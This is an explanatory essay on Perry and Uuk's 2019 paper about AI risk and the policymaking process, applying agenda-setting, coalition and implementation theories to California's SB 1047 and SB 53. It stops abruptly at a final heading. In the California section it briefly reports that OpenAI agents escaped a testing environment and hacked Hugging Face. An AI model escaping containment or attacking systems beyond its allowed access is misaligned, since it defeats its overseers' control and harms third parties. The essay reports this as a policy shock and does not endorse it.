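# Perry and Uuk on AI Risk and the Policymaking Process

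## What did Perry and Uuk argue, and how do they sort policies on AI risk?

AI governance is the study and practice of the institutions, rules and politics through which societies handle advanced artificial intelligence. Some people in the field work on catastrophic risks, such as very capable AI systems pursuing goals their makers never intended, or new AI weapons upsetting the balance between armed states. By the late 2010s, researchers had proposed many government policies to address these risks. In *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, Brandon Perry and Risto Uuk (2019) argued that these researchers had focused on which policies governments should adopt and paid too little attention to how governments adopt policies, carry them out and judge the results.

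Perry was then an independent researcher in Berkeley, California. Uuk was affiliated with Effective Altruism Estonia, a Tallinn group in the movement for using evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Their essay appeared on 8 May 2019 in *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*, an open-access journal. It began as a team project at the AI Safety Camp. *What is the AI Safety Camp?*, the announcement for the October 2018 camp in Prague, describes seven weeks of online study in small groups, then ten days of intensive work towards a paper, a long blog post or a code repository. The essay is an overview of political science for people who work on AI risk, and it ends with a list of more than thirty questions.

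### The missing step

Perry and Uuk found widely differing proposals in earlier work. Bill Joy, a computer scientist, called in 2000 for a complete moratorium on research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Grant Wilson argued for a treaty. Tom Everitt and colleagues wanted more money for safety research, while Carl Shulman and Daniel Dewey each proposed worldwide surveillance to catch rogue AGI projects. Others distrusted new rules. Matthew Scherer expected existing tort law, under which victims can sue for harm, to give companies some incentive to be careful, at least with the narrower AI of the day. Michael Guihot and colleagues warned that attempts to future-proof a law tend to fail.

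Almost all of this concerns the content of policy, but Perry and Uuk credit a few writers with looking at how policy is made. Ryan Calo, for example, had noted that governments lack expertise and suitable tools, and work from mistaken ideas of what AI is. Perry and Uuk therefore claim only that little work had been done on policymaking, which is easier to defend than a claim that nobody had thought about it.

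The closest thing to an overview of this neglected area was a blog post by Carrick Flynn (2017), *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, which separated two activities. AI strategy research studies how humanity can best get through the transition to a world with advanced AI. AI policy implementation is the practical work of getting there, in governments, companies and charities, through lobbying, funding and politics. Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, thought that implementation mostly had to wait until research had clarified the strategic picture. Jade Leung commented on a draft that this division left out research that compares policy mechanisms before anyone starts lobbying for one, and Flynn included the comment in an endnote. The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", so it is evidence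 of how people in the field divided up their work in 2017 but a poor guide to what Flynn thinks today.

Perry and Uuk take up Leung's point and add that even a well-researched policy has to pass through institutions that can change it. They argue that this process often distorts a policy, leaves it short of its aim or turns it against that aim, and that it rules out some options altogether. If they are right, Flynn's order of work is flawed, because strategists who settle on the best policy before asking how to get it passed may choose one that no legislature will enact. A commenter on Flynn's post had made a related objection, that policymaking has path dependencies of its own and that strategists who hold back lose influence to people who do not.

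To fill the gap, Perry and Uuk propose a research field called AI policymaking strategy. By their definition, researchers in this field would study how governments make policy and work out what that means for drafting policies, campaigning for them, planning the work of organisations and, finally, AI governance as a whole. They place it alongside the three areas in *AI Governance*, Dafoe's (2018) research agenda for the Future of Humanity Institute: the technical landscape (what AI can do and what its progress depends on), AI politics (how firms, governments and publics compete and cooperate) and ideal governance (which arrangements people would choose if they could cooperate). As Perry and Uuk see it, researchers in politics and ideal governance take a high-level view and ask what humanity ought to do, while policymaking strategists ask what particular people can do with the means available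 to them.

The most ambitious part of the definition is its ending. Lobbyists have always studied legislatures, but Perry and Uuk also want findings about policymaking to change which solutions researchers work on. If a government needs five years to pass a law and a safeguard has to be in place in three, for example, researchers have a reason to look for a safeguard that needs no new law.

Perry and Uuk organise the subject by the policy cycle, a model that divides policymaking into five stages. They have federal republics in mind, and most of their examples come from the United States.

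- **Agenda-setting:** some condition in society becomes a problem that officials think government should deal with.
- **Formulation:** officials, experts and interest groups work out possible responses.
- **Adoption:** decision-makers approve, modify or abandon a proposal.
- **Implementation:** agencies carry the adopted policy into effect.
- **Evaluation:** officials or researchers find out whether the policy meets its goals, what it costs and what else it has caused.

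The stages overlap in practice. Officials estimate a policy's effects long before it becomes law, and how an agency carries out a policy can change how people understand the problem. Perry and Uuk discuss the first two stages together, mainly using the multiple streams framework, a theory of how issues reach the government's agenda.

### Policy X

Perry and Uuk illustrate their point with an imaginary law. In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build a global "AI nanny", a system that would watch the world and prevent anyone from creating superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Perry and Uuk suppose that someone drafts a law to do this, which they call Policy X. A government would have to pass the law before it could protect anyone, and they ask three questions about it. Can a government realistically implement it? How can policymakers make sure that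 it has the intended outputs and outcomes? Which strategies of design and advocacy would improve the odds on both counts?

Outputs are what a government does under a policy, and outcomes are what changes in society as a result. The output of Policy X would be a working surveillance apparatus, and the outcome would be a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. A government could achieve the output but not the outcome, for instance if the apparatus could not monitor laboratories abroad. It could also fail to achieve the output, because the legislature and the executive both handle the law and either may change it. Even if the apparatus is built as planned, officials may later use it for other purposes, which is known as mission creep. A drafter who expects this can write oversight into the law from the start. Perry and Uuk hope for this kind of benefit, where knowledge of a late stage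 in the cycle changes what is written at an early one.

Perry and Uuk describe Goertzel's system in one place as a limited form of AGI and in another as a narrow AI, meaning one built for a restricted task. A legislature would have to settle which it is, because a law that orders the building of a limited AGI to prevent a more dangerous one would need safeguards, and would provoke opposition, that a law about a narrow monitoring tool might avoid. Perry and Uuk also leave aside whether worldwide surveillance is a good idea. Policy X illustrates how a proposal can go wrong inside government, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

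### How directly a policy bears on the risk

Perry and Uuk sort policies before following them through the cycle, because different policies run into different obstacles. They take one set of categories from Brundage and Bryson's *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Brundage and Bryson argued that governments already had a *de facto* AI policy, made up of a patchwork of rules and spending, in response to people who thought it too early for any AI policy. Direct AI policy targets the technology, as rules for driverless cars do. Indirect AI policy is nominally about something else but still affects AI. For example, patent law shapes which products companies develop, and minimum wages change the return on automation. AI-relevant policy neither targets AI nor affects it much, but the officials responsible for it ought to know where AI is heading. Brundage and Bryson's examples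 were education, urban planning and welfare. In *AI Federalism*, a study of AI policy in the German states, Jobin, Güttel and colleagues (2021) likewise interpret this category as policy in other domains that would benefit from knowledge about AI.

Perry and Uuk keep the labels but use them to distinguish policies that aim directly at reducing AI risk from those that aim at it indirectly. Direct AI risk policies explicitly govern AI to reduce risk, and include funding for safety research, rules for developing AGI and international agreements. Indirect ones either affect AI without explicitly governing it or deal with the consequences of its use. A stronger privacy law would be indirect, because it would shrink the supply of training data and so slow AI development. So would a basic income for people whom automation puts out of work, if mass unemployment might otherwise destabilise society.

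The meaning of "relevant" changes most. In 2016, Brundage and Bryson called a policy relevant if it needed to take account of AI. For example, a school curriculum that will still be in use in twenty years should reflect what machines may be able to do by then. For Perry and Uuk in 2019, a relevant policy does not address AI or its consequences but makes good AI risk policy easier to develop and carry out. Their example is a change in government procedures to ease the "pacing problem", the tendency of law to lag behind technology. Because relevant policies in this newer sense improve AI policy, rather than being improved by knowledge of AI, the 2016 examples do not belong in the 2019 category.

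The revised scheme also sorts policies inconsistently, sometimes by their aims and sometimes by their effects. A parliament that strengthens privacy law usually aims to protect privacy, not to address AI risk directly or indirectly, so the law can enter the scheme only through its effect on training data. Even then, it counts as risk reduction only if slower AI development is safer, which Perry and Uuk assume here without arguing for it. The categories are most useful as a reminder that laws that don't mention AI may matter to people who worry about it, and less useful for deciding whether a given law belongs on the list.

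### What kind of fight a policy starts

The other set of categories comes from the American political scientist Theodore Lowi. In *Four Systems of Policy, Politics, and Choice*, Lowi (1972) assumed that "policies determine politics", reversing the usual view among political scientists, because governments coerce and different ways of coercing people provoke different kinds of conflict. He asked whether a statute's coercion is immediate or remote, and whether it works on individual conduct or through the environment in which people act. A subsidy is remote because the only compulsion lies in the taxes that pay for it. A ban on fraudulent advertising works on individual conduct because it applies to one advertiser at a time. A change in the central bank's interest rate works through the environment because it alters everybody's incentive to invest, without officials needing to know that any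 particular investor exists.

The answers to the two questions about coercion combine into four types of policy. Regulatory policy is immediate and works on individual conduct. Redistributive policy, such as a progressive income tax, is immediate and works through the environment. Distributive policy, such as nineteenth-century land grants, is remote and works on individual conduct. Constituent policy, such as creating a new agency, is remote and works through the environment. Perry and Uuk leave out the two questions and describe each type by what it does. Regulatory policies restrict or encourage behaviour, distributive ones pay for projects that benefit one group, redistributive ones shift wealth across society, and constituent ones change the make-up and rules of government. This is simpler to apply, but it drops Lowi's reason for expecting the types to differ politically.

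Perry and Uuk do not combine the two schemes. Crossed with each other, they give the following table of the essay's own examples.

| | Regulatory | Distributive | Redistributive | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | AI safety standards | Funding for AI safety research | – | – |
| **Indirect** | Stronger privacy law | – | Basic income | – |
| **Relevant** | – | – | – | Changes to government procedure |

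The essay explicitly places only basic income in both schemes. The other four placements follow from the definitions, and some are open to dispute. Lowi remarked that adding even a vague, mild anti-discrimination clause to an education subsidy can overturn the usual politics of subsidies. By the same reasoning, funding for AI safety research is distributive while it has no conditions, and starts to become regulatory once laboratories must pass a test to receive it. In *Comment on Theodore J. Lowi's 'The State in Politics'*, a scholar who had tried to use the categories admits never knowing where to draw the lines between them, and adds that older agencies always seemed to administer several types of policy at once.

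Perry and Uuk summarize Lowi's assumption as "policy creates politics" and illustrate it with two policies that might both reduce existential risk. On their account, a basic income would move a great deal of money between classes, so the whole country would probably argue about it, divided largely between those who gain and those who lose. AI safety standards would also have opponents, unless the industry regulated itself voluntarily, but the public rarely takes much interest in regulation, so the dispute would stay mostly among regulators, experts and business. Advocates of basic income therefore need a mass following, while advocates of safety standards need technical credibility and access to the relevant officials.

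Lowi's evidence both supports and complicates the contrast. Lowi coded 17 published case studies of American federal policies, most of them from the 1930s to the 1950s. In the redistributive cases, the sides formed along stable, ideological lines, and presidents generally took the lead. In the regulatory cases, trade associations bargained in mostly unstable coalitions, and Congress dominated, doing much of the rewriting on the floor. In a separate count covering 62 bills, members offered an average of 5.8 amendments per distributive bill, 9.1 per redistributive bill and 12.8 per regulatory bill. Over the sponsor's objections, the House added at least two significant amendments to 67 per cent of the regulatory bills and to none of the distributive bills.

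A quiet fight over safety standards may still be a hard one for their supporters, because legislators rewrote regulatory bills more than any other kind, and Perry and Uuk's main worry is that the process will turn a policy into something else. How far this pattern applies to other legislatures, or to the present Congress, is uncertain. Lowi's 17 cases also include no constituent policies, the type in the bottom row of the table, so they offer no support for predictions about the politics of reforming government procedure, which is Perry and Uuk's only example of a "relevant" policy.

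Political scientists have also questioned how much the thesis explains. Heinelt's *Policies determine politics* discusses doubts about applying it to single sectors such as pensions or migration, and notes that policies cannot really be separated from their history. In the published reviews of *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, a reviewer asked whether there was a newer model than Lowi's. Perry and Uuk replied that scholars still used Lowi's heavily and that alternatives could be left to future research. Lowi's categories are useful for guessing, before a bill exists, who will oppose it. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, instead sorts legislation by the harm it addresses, the design of the intervention and the actor it targets, which is useful to a lawyer facing the more than 1,200 AI bills that American state lawmakers introduced in 2025.

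### Which policies first?

If policies differ in the politics they create, the order in which a government tries them may matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that there may be a preferred order for developing technologies, and Perry and Uuk make a parallel claim about AI risk policies. They give three reasons to try one policy before another: it uses less political capital, its failure would do less damage, or it makes later policies easier to pass. Their example of the third reason is an advisory body, which regulates nobody but may mean that some officials already understand the subject when the government considers a proposal that is harder to pass.

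Perry and Uuk do not offer a ranking, and their reasons can conflict. A modest law may be easy to pass but use up the attention that a stronger one needed, or let legislators feel that they have dealt with the matter. Flynn had drawn a more cautious lesson from similar premises, arguing that most concrete proposals should wait until the strategic picture is clear, because it is hard to pass the exact opposite of a law one has recently lobbied for. Flynn made an exception for a few robust proposals, such as funding safety research. Perry and Uuk's reasoning points towards starting earlier, with policies whose failure would be tolerable. Which approach is better depends on whether early laws can be undone without too much difficulty, and neither Flynn nor Perry and Uuk provide evidence on that.

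## How does a proposal to reduce AI risk reach the agenda and become law?

Governments ignore most of the proposals researchers send them. Perry and Uuk explain which ones get a hearing using the multiple streams framework, which the political scientist John Kingdon set out in 1984. Signé's 2026 review for the Brookings Institution, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, traces the framework to an earlier "garbage can" model, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers move through an organisation separately and meet in unpredictable ways. Kingdon described three streams running side by side through a political system: the problems people want solved, the solutions experts are working on, and politics, meaning elections, campaigns and the public mood. An issue gets onto the government's agenda when the three come together.

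### From a condition to a problem

Perry and Uuk give three requirements for a bad condition to become a policy problem: the public, or some group, has to find it intolerable, government has to be able to do something about it, and people have to regard it as government's business. Statistics can help meet the first requirement, and for AI, Perry and Uuk suggest measures such as the rate of technical progress or the spread of autonomous weapons. They also think few people have much reason to organise around AI risks, because the risks seem remote, abstract and uncertain.

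How people frame a problem affects whether government takes it up and what it then does. If officials treat disabled people's access to transport as a transport problem, they can buy some special vans, but if they treat it as a civil rights problem, they have to refit buses and subways so that everyone can use them. Perry and Uuk expect framing to matter in the same way for autonomous weapons, which one person may see as making war more humane and another as making governments more willing to fight.

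A focusing event is a sudden event that draws attention to a problem, as the Sandy Hook school shooting did for American gun laws. Perry and Uuk's example for AI is from 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. They call it a "Sputnik moment" that set off much discussion of AI's future, especially in China. The example is awkward for people who want to reduce risk, because the original Sputnik spurred a technological race, and an event like AlphaGo's win could also put AI on the agenda as a contest to be won. Perry and Uuk do warn that advocates should head off framings that feed arms races.

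Perry and Uuk also write that there "must be" a focusing event before the public takes up an issue, which is too strong. According to Paul Cairney and Nikolaos Zahariadis, whose hypotheses Signé summarises, a problem can also gain recognition through a sudden change in an indicator or evidence that an earlier policy has failed.

### Public mood and changes of government

Decision-makers watch opinion polls and interest groups, and a new administration can abruptly drop its predecessor's priorities. Perry and Uuk therefore advise advocates to consider their audience. Asking a nationalistic government to give the United Nations a larger role will probably fail and may damage the advocates' credibility, but a proposal for a two-country agreement to prevent accidents may have a chance.

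Interest in AI safety has risen and fallen sharply. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, contrasts the "AI Safety Summit" that Britain held in November 2023 with its successor in Paris in early 2025. The organisers called the Paris meeting an "AI Action Summit", and the American vice president, JD Vance, said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

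President Trump's stated position on AI changed even faster in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). He also dismissed calls from within the industry for a slowdown as a "conspiracy" (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). By early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

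An advocate could reasonably conclude that Washington had become more willing to discuss AI risk but no more willing to regulate companies. It would be unwise to infer much more, because the president's tone changed several times in ten weeks, which is less time than it usually takes to draft a serious bill. Whittlestone recommends preparing blueprints while they are still politically hopeless, so they are ready if interest returns.

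### Which proposals survive

Perry and Uuk describe the stream of solutions as a "soup" of competing ideas, from which officials choose very few. A proposal has to be technically feasible, fit prevailing values, require an acceptable amount of money and political capital, and be tolerable to the public. It also needs a clear account of how its provisions would achieve its aim, and it can't have large loopholes. Policy X, the imaginary law to build a worldwide AI monitor, would struggle to meet nearly all of these criteria.

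Who puts a proposal forward also matters. In the American federal government, serious proposals come mainly from the president's staff, congressional leaders, agencies, interest groups and temporary bodies set up to investigate one subject. Agencies mostly suggest small adjustments. Perry and Uuk ask whether people worried about AI should press for more temporary bodies, which can develop policies that their eventual sponsors lack the expertise to write.

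### How many chances are there?

The streams rarely join by themselves. Policy entrepreneurs, who may be officials, lobbyists or campaigners, have to connect a problem with a solution while the politics are favourable. They have only a short time to do this, and a failure can end the opportunity. For example, Bill Clinton made health care reform a priority in his 1992 campaign, but the opportunity ended when his administration could not pass its bill.

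Perry and Uuk's most important inference about AI is that if policy windows are rare, people trying to reduce risks that need action by states will have few chances to do so, and may have none before a dangerous system arrives. An arms race may be one such risk. States act through the policymaking process, and major proposals get through it only when a window is open.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because Perry and Uuk do not estimate how often policy windows open, which depends on how many governments could address the risk. A safety standard that fails at the federal level may pass in a state legislature. Political scientists call the search for a more favorable forum "venue shopping". There are fewer venues for addressing an arms race, since a state legislature cannot negotiate a treaty with China. The inference is therefore most worrying for risks that only a few national governments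 can address.

### Getting onto the agenda is not enough

Later research by Thomas Birkland found that focusing events do not automatically open policy windows. According to Signé's summary, an event's effect depends on whether the public already cares about the subject, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to act. A frightening AI accident might therefore change very little if its cause were disputed and no group were ready to campaign.

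Kingdon's framework also did not explain why governments take up many issues and then do nothing about them. Nicole Herweg and colleagues addressed this in 2015 by dividing the joining of the streams into two stages. In the first, policy entrepreneurs attach a solution to a problem and produce a proposal. In the second, political leaders try to get it adopted, and party numbers and veto powers start to matter. Camilla Bakken Øvald revised this in 2024, arguing that the first stage often yields only a commitment to do something. If the commitment is vague, newcomers at the second stage can reopen the definition of the problem and the design of the solution as well as the politics.

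Perry and Uuk treat adopting a policy as a separate stage from getting it onto the agenda. But their discussion of policy windows is mostly about reaching the agenda, and they count chances as though one window were enough. On Herweg's and Øvald's accounts, a proposal must succeed twice, first in reaching the agenda and then in being adopted, and different people with different skills often lead the two efforts.

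### Coalitions, beliefs and vetoes

For adoption, Perry and Uuk turn to the advocacy coalition framework, developed by Paul Sabatier and colleagues. An advocacy coalition is a loose alliance of officials, researchers, companies and campaigners who work towards the same policy over a long period. Shared beliefs hold it together, and these come in three levels:

- **Deep core beliefs** concern human nature, the role of government and the ranking of values such as liberty and equality.
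- **Policy core beliefs** apply those convictions to one area of policy. A belief that the state should hold AI developers to safety standards would belong here.
- **Secondary beliefs** concern narrow matters of rules and procedure, such as which agency should receive a report and how quickly.

People rarely give up beliefs at the two upper levels, because that means giving up fundamental values. Opposed coalitions may read the same evidence differently, come to distrust each other and eventually see each other as evil. Secondary beliefs take less evidence and bargaining to change. A company that rejects licensing on principle might still accept a longer reporting deadline, and a campaigner can concede it without abandoning the campaign.

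One coalition usually dominates an area of policy until an outside shock, or a change in policy itself, shifts power to another. Even a dominant coalition may not get everything it wants, because a controversial bill typically has to pass several veto points, where a person or body can block or weaken it. Each gives the losing side another chance, so opponents who fail to persuade a committee chair may still persuade the governor. When only a few people make the decisions, one coalition can monopolise the subject.

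People worried about AI need to decide which allies to take on. Perry and Uuk point out that joining one coalition can provoke its rivals. They also note that some parts of AI policy had no settled coalitions yet in 2019, which left room to encourage cooperation before positions hardened.

### Should advocates manipulate decision-makers?

Perry and Uuk write that policy entrepreneurs "manipulate the decision-maker into achieving their intended policy goals". Entrepreneurs may present an option as a loss, because people will take greater risks to avoid losses, or appeal to symbols and to a politician's identity. They may also use "salami tactics", which break a large reform into steps so that each one seems less risky. In Perry and Uuk's example from AI, campaigners against autonomous weapons got little attention when they talked about "armed quadcopters", but a great deal when they changed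 the name and released a short film about "slaughterbots". Perry and Uuk ask what such tactics will do to the field in the long run, but conclude that people working on AI risk may have to accept them as inevitable if they want to succeed.

This view has some merit as a description of politics. Decision-makers have too little time to study most questions, and facts alone cannot determine what kind of question they face. Perry and Uuk borrow an example from Zahariadis, that more information can explain how AIDS spreads but cannot settle whether it is a health, educational, political or moral issue. If advocates of caution don't choose a frame, their opponents will. Perry and Uuk cite Seth Baum's warning that companies could cast doubt on the dangers of superintelligence out of self-interest, much as tobacco firms did with cancer research. Signé also takes such tactics for granted, and recommends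 that policymakers consider limiting scrutiny of controversial aspects and building commitment in increments.

But this argument shows only that framing is unavoidable, not that manipulation is. When someone calls a weapon a "slaughterbot", a legislator can see the loaded word and argue with it, but it is much harder to argue with a plan one has not seen. Signé describes a form of step-by-step commitment in which decision-makers approve each piece before the full scope of the change is politically visible. Legislators in that position have not really consented to the policy, and their voters cannot hold them to account for it. This is a serious objection to any use of the tactic, especially for rules that might concentrate control over a powerful technology. Whittlestone sensibly recommends policies that genuinely serve other goals as well as safety, and rejects attempts to pass safety policy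 under false pretences.

Perry and Uuk also raise the risk of backlash, asking whether publicising a list of AI failures might stigmatise the technology prematurely or produce ineffective policies. They also say that policy entrepreneurs need access to decision-makers, and that this access depends on legitimacy. Together, these points count against manipulation even on purely strategic grounds. A group that expects to need several policy windows over many years must keep its access to officials, and an official who feels tricked is unlikely to work with it again.

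A legislature can still go step by step, passing a modest law while its sponsors say openly that they may want a stronger one later. Opponents then know what the sponsors may seek, and everyone can learn from the first law before the vote on a second.

### California, 2024 to 2026

Perry and Uuk wrote five years before California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 and did not predict what followed, so anyone who applies their theories to the bill does so in hindsight. The case is still a good test because mostly the same people tried twice to regulate the most powerful AI models, with different results.

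State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophic uses of large models, such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. According to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, the bill would have required developers to test their models, submit to annual outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down promptly. It would also have imposed a form of liability on them. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, strongly opposed it, Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

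The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that the state must not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to regulating models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. In Herweg's terms, the first joining had succeeded and the second had failed at a veto point. The outcome was close to Øvald's vague commitment, because the governor had publicly accepted the problem and promised to look for another solution.

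Newsom then brought in a group of AI experts, the kind of temporary body Perry and Uuk had in mind, which published its report in June 2025. On 9 July, Wiener announced that he was adding transparency rules to another bill, SB 53, drawing on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced models, to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

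The advocacy coalition framework fits this sequence fairly well. Wiener's side kept its central belief, that the state should oversee companies whose models might cause a catastrophe, and compromised on how to do it. Even the state's chamber of commerce, in a statement welcoming the veto, called regulatory efforts to promote AI safety critical (CalChamber, 2024). Yet it is doubtful that the concessions were all secondary. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the new law gave up safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied. Many supporters of SB 1047 would have said that those provisions were the bill's main purpose. It is easy to call whatever a coalition gave up "secondary" after the bargain, which makes the theory hard to disprove.

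California had not suffered an AI disaster before either bill, so a law on catastrophic risk can evidently pass without one. The shock came afterwards, in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said that the incident fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

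Here Birkland's conditions were largely in place. The harm was concrete, campaigners had been organised since 2024, and they had an old bill to draw on. On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which required state agencies to study a "kill switch", independent checks on developers' safety reports and a wider definition of reportable incidents. Kuang noted that some of these ideas came from the bill Newsom had vetoed. The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, went further. They included mandatory state standards, power to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap the use of AI to design its successors.

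As of early December 2026, SB 53 is in effect. The recommendations have reached the agenda with unusual force, but their supporters still have to get them passed into law. *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (Focal News, 2026) reports that Newsom, who leaves office in January, has said he is "ready to go" but wants legislative leaders to agree before he calls a special session. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that he was planning an order to let agencies prepare for new rules before the legislature passes them. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

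The Californian record suggests that Perry and Uuk were right to worry about veto points but perhaps too pessimistic about policy windows. Clinton's failure closed one, but Newsom's veto led to a weaker law within a year and a serious attempt at a stronger one the year after. SB 53 was also fairly openly incremental. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy and say it should not be the last word. They add that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

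California is a favourable case, however, because its governor accepted the problem from the start and its legislature had already voted for a stronger bill. Opponents can also move the contest to another venue. In September 2026, senators were negotiating a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If Congress passed it in that form, the contest over California's rules would move to Washington, where the president opposes "robust regulation".

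## What decides whether an adopted policy reduces risk?

A law on AI risk has to be carried out before it can reduce that risk. Agencies have to write detailed rules, hire people who understand the technology and check whether companies comply, and an adopted policy can fail at any of these points. Perry and Uuk report that scholars of implementation are mostly pessimistic about how far policies can change society. They also take from those scholars some ideas about what successful policies had in common.

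### Capacity and will

The simplest explanation comes from the education researcher Milbrey McLaughlin, who in 1987 traced a policy's success to local capacity and will. Capacity means the training, money and staff available to the people who carry out the policy. Will means their attitudes, motivation and beliefs. Capacity is easier to change, because a government can raise a budget or bring in consultants, but officials who think a policy is pointless may keep thinking so whatever their budget. An agency could hire excellent engineers to inspect AI models and still inspect very little if its director didn't believe the danger was real.

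On capacity, Perry and Uuk cited estimates that $9 million to $20 million a year was going into work on AI risk. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the largest funder in the field committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the main funders, lists expected giving for 2026 that adds up to about $1.8 billion, though the estimates are rough and count some money twice.

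For a law, capacity in McLaughlin's sense belongs to the regulator that enforces it and the companies that must obey it. Neither the old figure nor the new ones measure that capacity, because these funders mostly pay for work outside government. More grants could even hurt a regulator, because Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries to compete for talent, and the regulator needs some of the same people.

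Perry and Uuk used opinion surveys to assess will, but misread one of them. They wrote that only 8 per cent of the most-cited AI authors thought human-level AI would be extremely bad for humanity. The 8 per cent is actually the average probability that this group gave to that outcome. The survey's organisers had told respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist one day, and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Across all respondents, the average probability given to the worst outcome was 18 per cent.

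The mistake matters because Perry and Uuk later cite the survey as a sign that AI experts were not ready to deal with AI risk. Experts who, on average, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 8 per cent may be quite ready to act, since people take precautions against far less likely disasters.

Perry and Uuk correctly reported a second survey, in which machine learning researchers gave a median probability of 5 per cent to an extremely bad outcome. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 round, in which the median was again 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent. In that round, 38 per cent of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, down from 48 per cent in 2022. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader ran it again in 2024, with results to follow.

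For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies add no new safeguards. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so these estimates can't be compared with estimates of human extinction.

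The essay cited a finding that 82 per cent of Americans wanted AI and robots managed carefully. Respondents to newer polls have faced harder questions. In 2025, Gallup found that 80 per cent of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 86 per cent support for independent safety standards for AI companies. In October 2026, 66 per cent wanted more regulation, six points more than in December 2025, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Apart from Navigator's own comparison, the wording varies too much for these polls to show a trend. They also measure what voters want, and voters can press legislators to stand by a law but do not carry it out.

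Perry and Uuk add that communities differ in how ready they are to accept a problem and spend resources on it. The stages of readiness are no awareness, denial, vague awareness, preplanning, preparation, initiation and stabilisation. Perry and Uuk concede that nobody has a good evidence-based method for winning a community over. Going by the 2026 polls, the American public is past denial, but worrying about AI is far from preparation, the stage when people start committing money and staff.

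### Five conditions for carrying out a law

Perry and Uuk use Paul Sabatier's work on coalitions to explain how policies are adopted. Sabatier also studied implementation with Daniel Mazmanian, and in 1979 they used successful examples to identify five conditions for success.

1. The policy rests on a sound theory of how to get its target group to behave as intended. A duty to report AI accidents, for example, helps only if companies notice their accidents and somebody learns from the reports.
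2. The instructions and structures are unambiguous. A company can tell whether a rule covers it, what it has to do and which authority it answers to.
3. The leaders in charge have political and managerial skill, and are committed to the policy's goals.
4. Organised groups, key legislators and the courts support the policy throughout implementation. Winning the original vote is not enough, because a later legislature can cut the budget and a court can strike down the rules.
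5. Other policies and social or economic changes do not seriously weaken the policy's priority over time. In a recession, or a race with a rival country, safety rules may start to look like a luxury.

Perry and Uuk take advice on drafting statutes from a 1980 paper by the pair cited earlier. A statute should give people incentives to change their behaviour, provide enough money, rank its goals clearly and contain few veto points. If a law tells an agency to promote both safety and innovation without ranking them, the agency will have to choose when they conflict, probably under pressure from the companies it regulates.

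The advice on veto points is in tension with the oversight that Perry and Uuk suggest for Policy X, their imaginary surveillance law, because an overseer who can stop the surveillance is a veto point. Slower implementation is probably worth accepting for a law that grants dangerous powers, but a simple reporting duty needs fewer checks.

Sabatier and Mazmanian drew their conditions from successful policies, so the list alone does not show how many failed policies also met them. The list is more useful for spotting trouble in advance than for predicting that a policy will work.

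### Why AI risk fits the conditions badly

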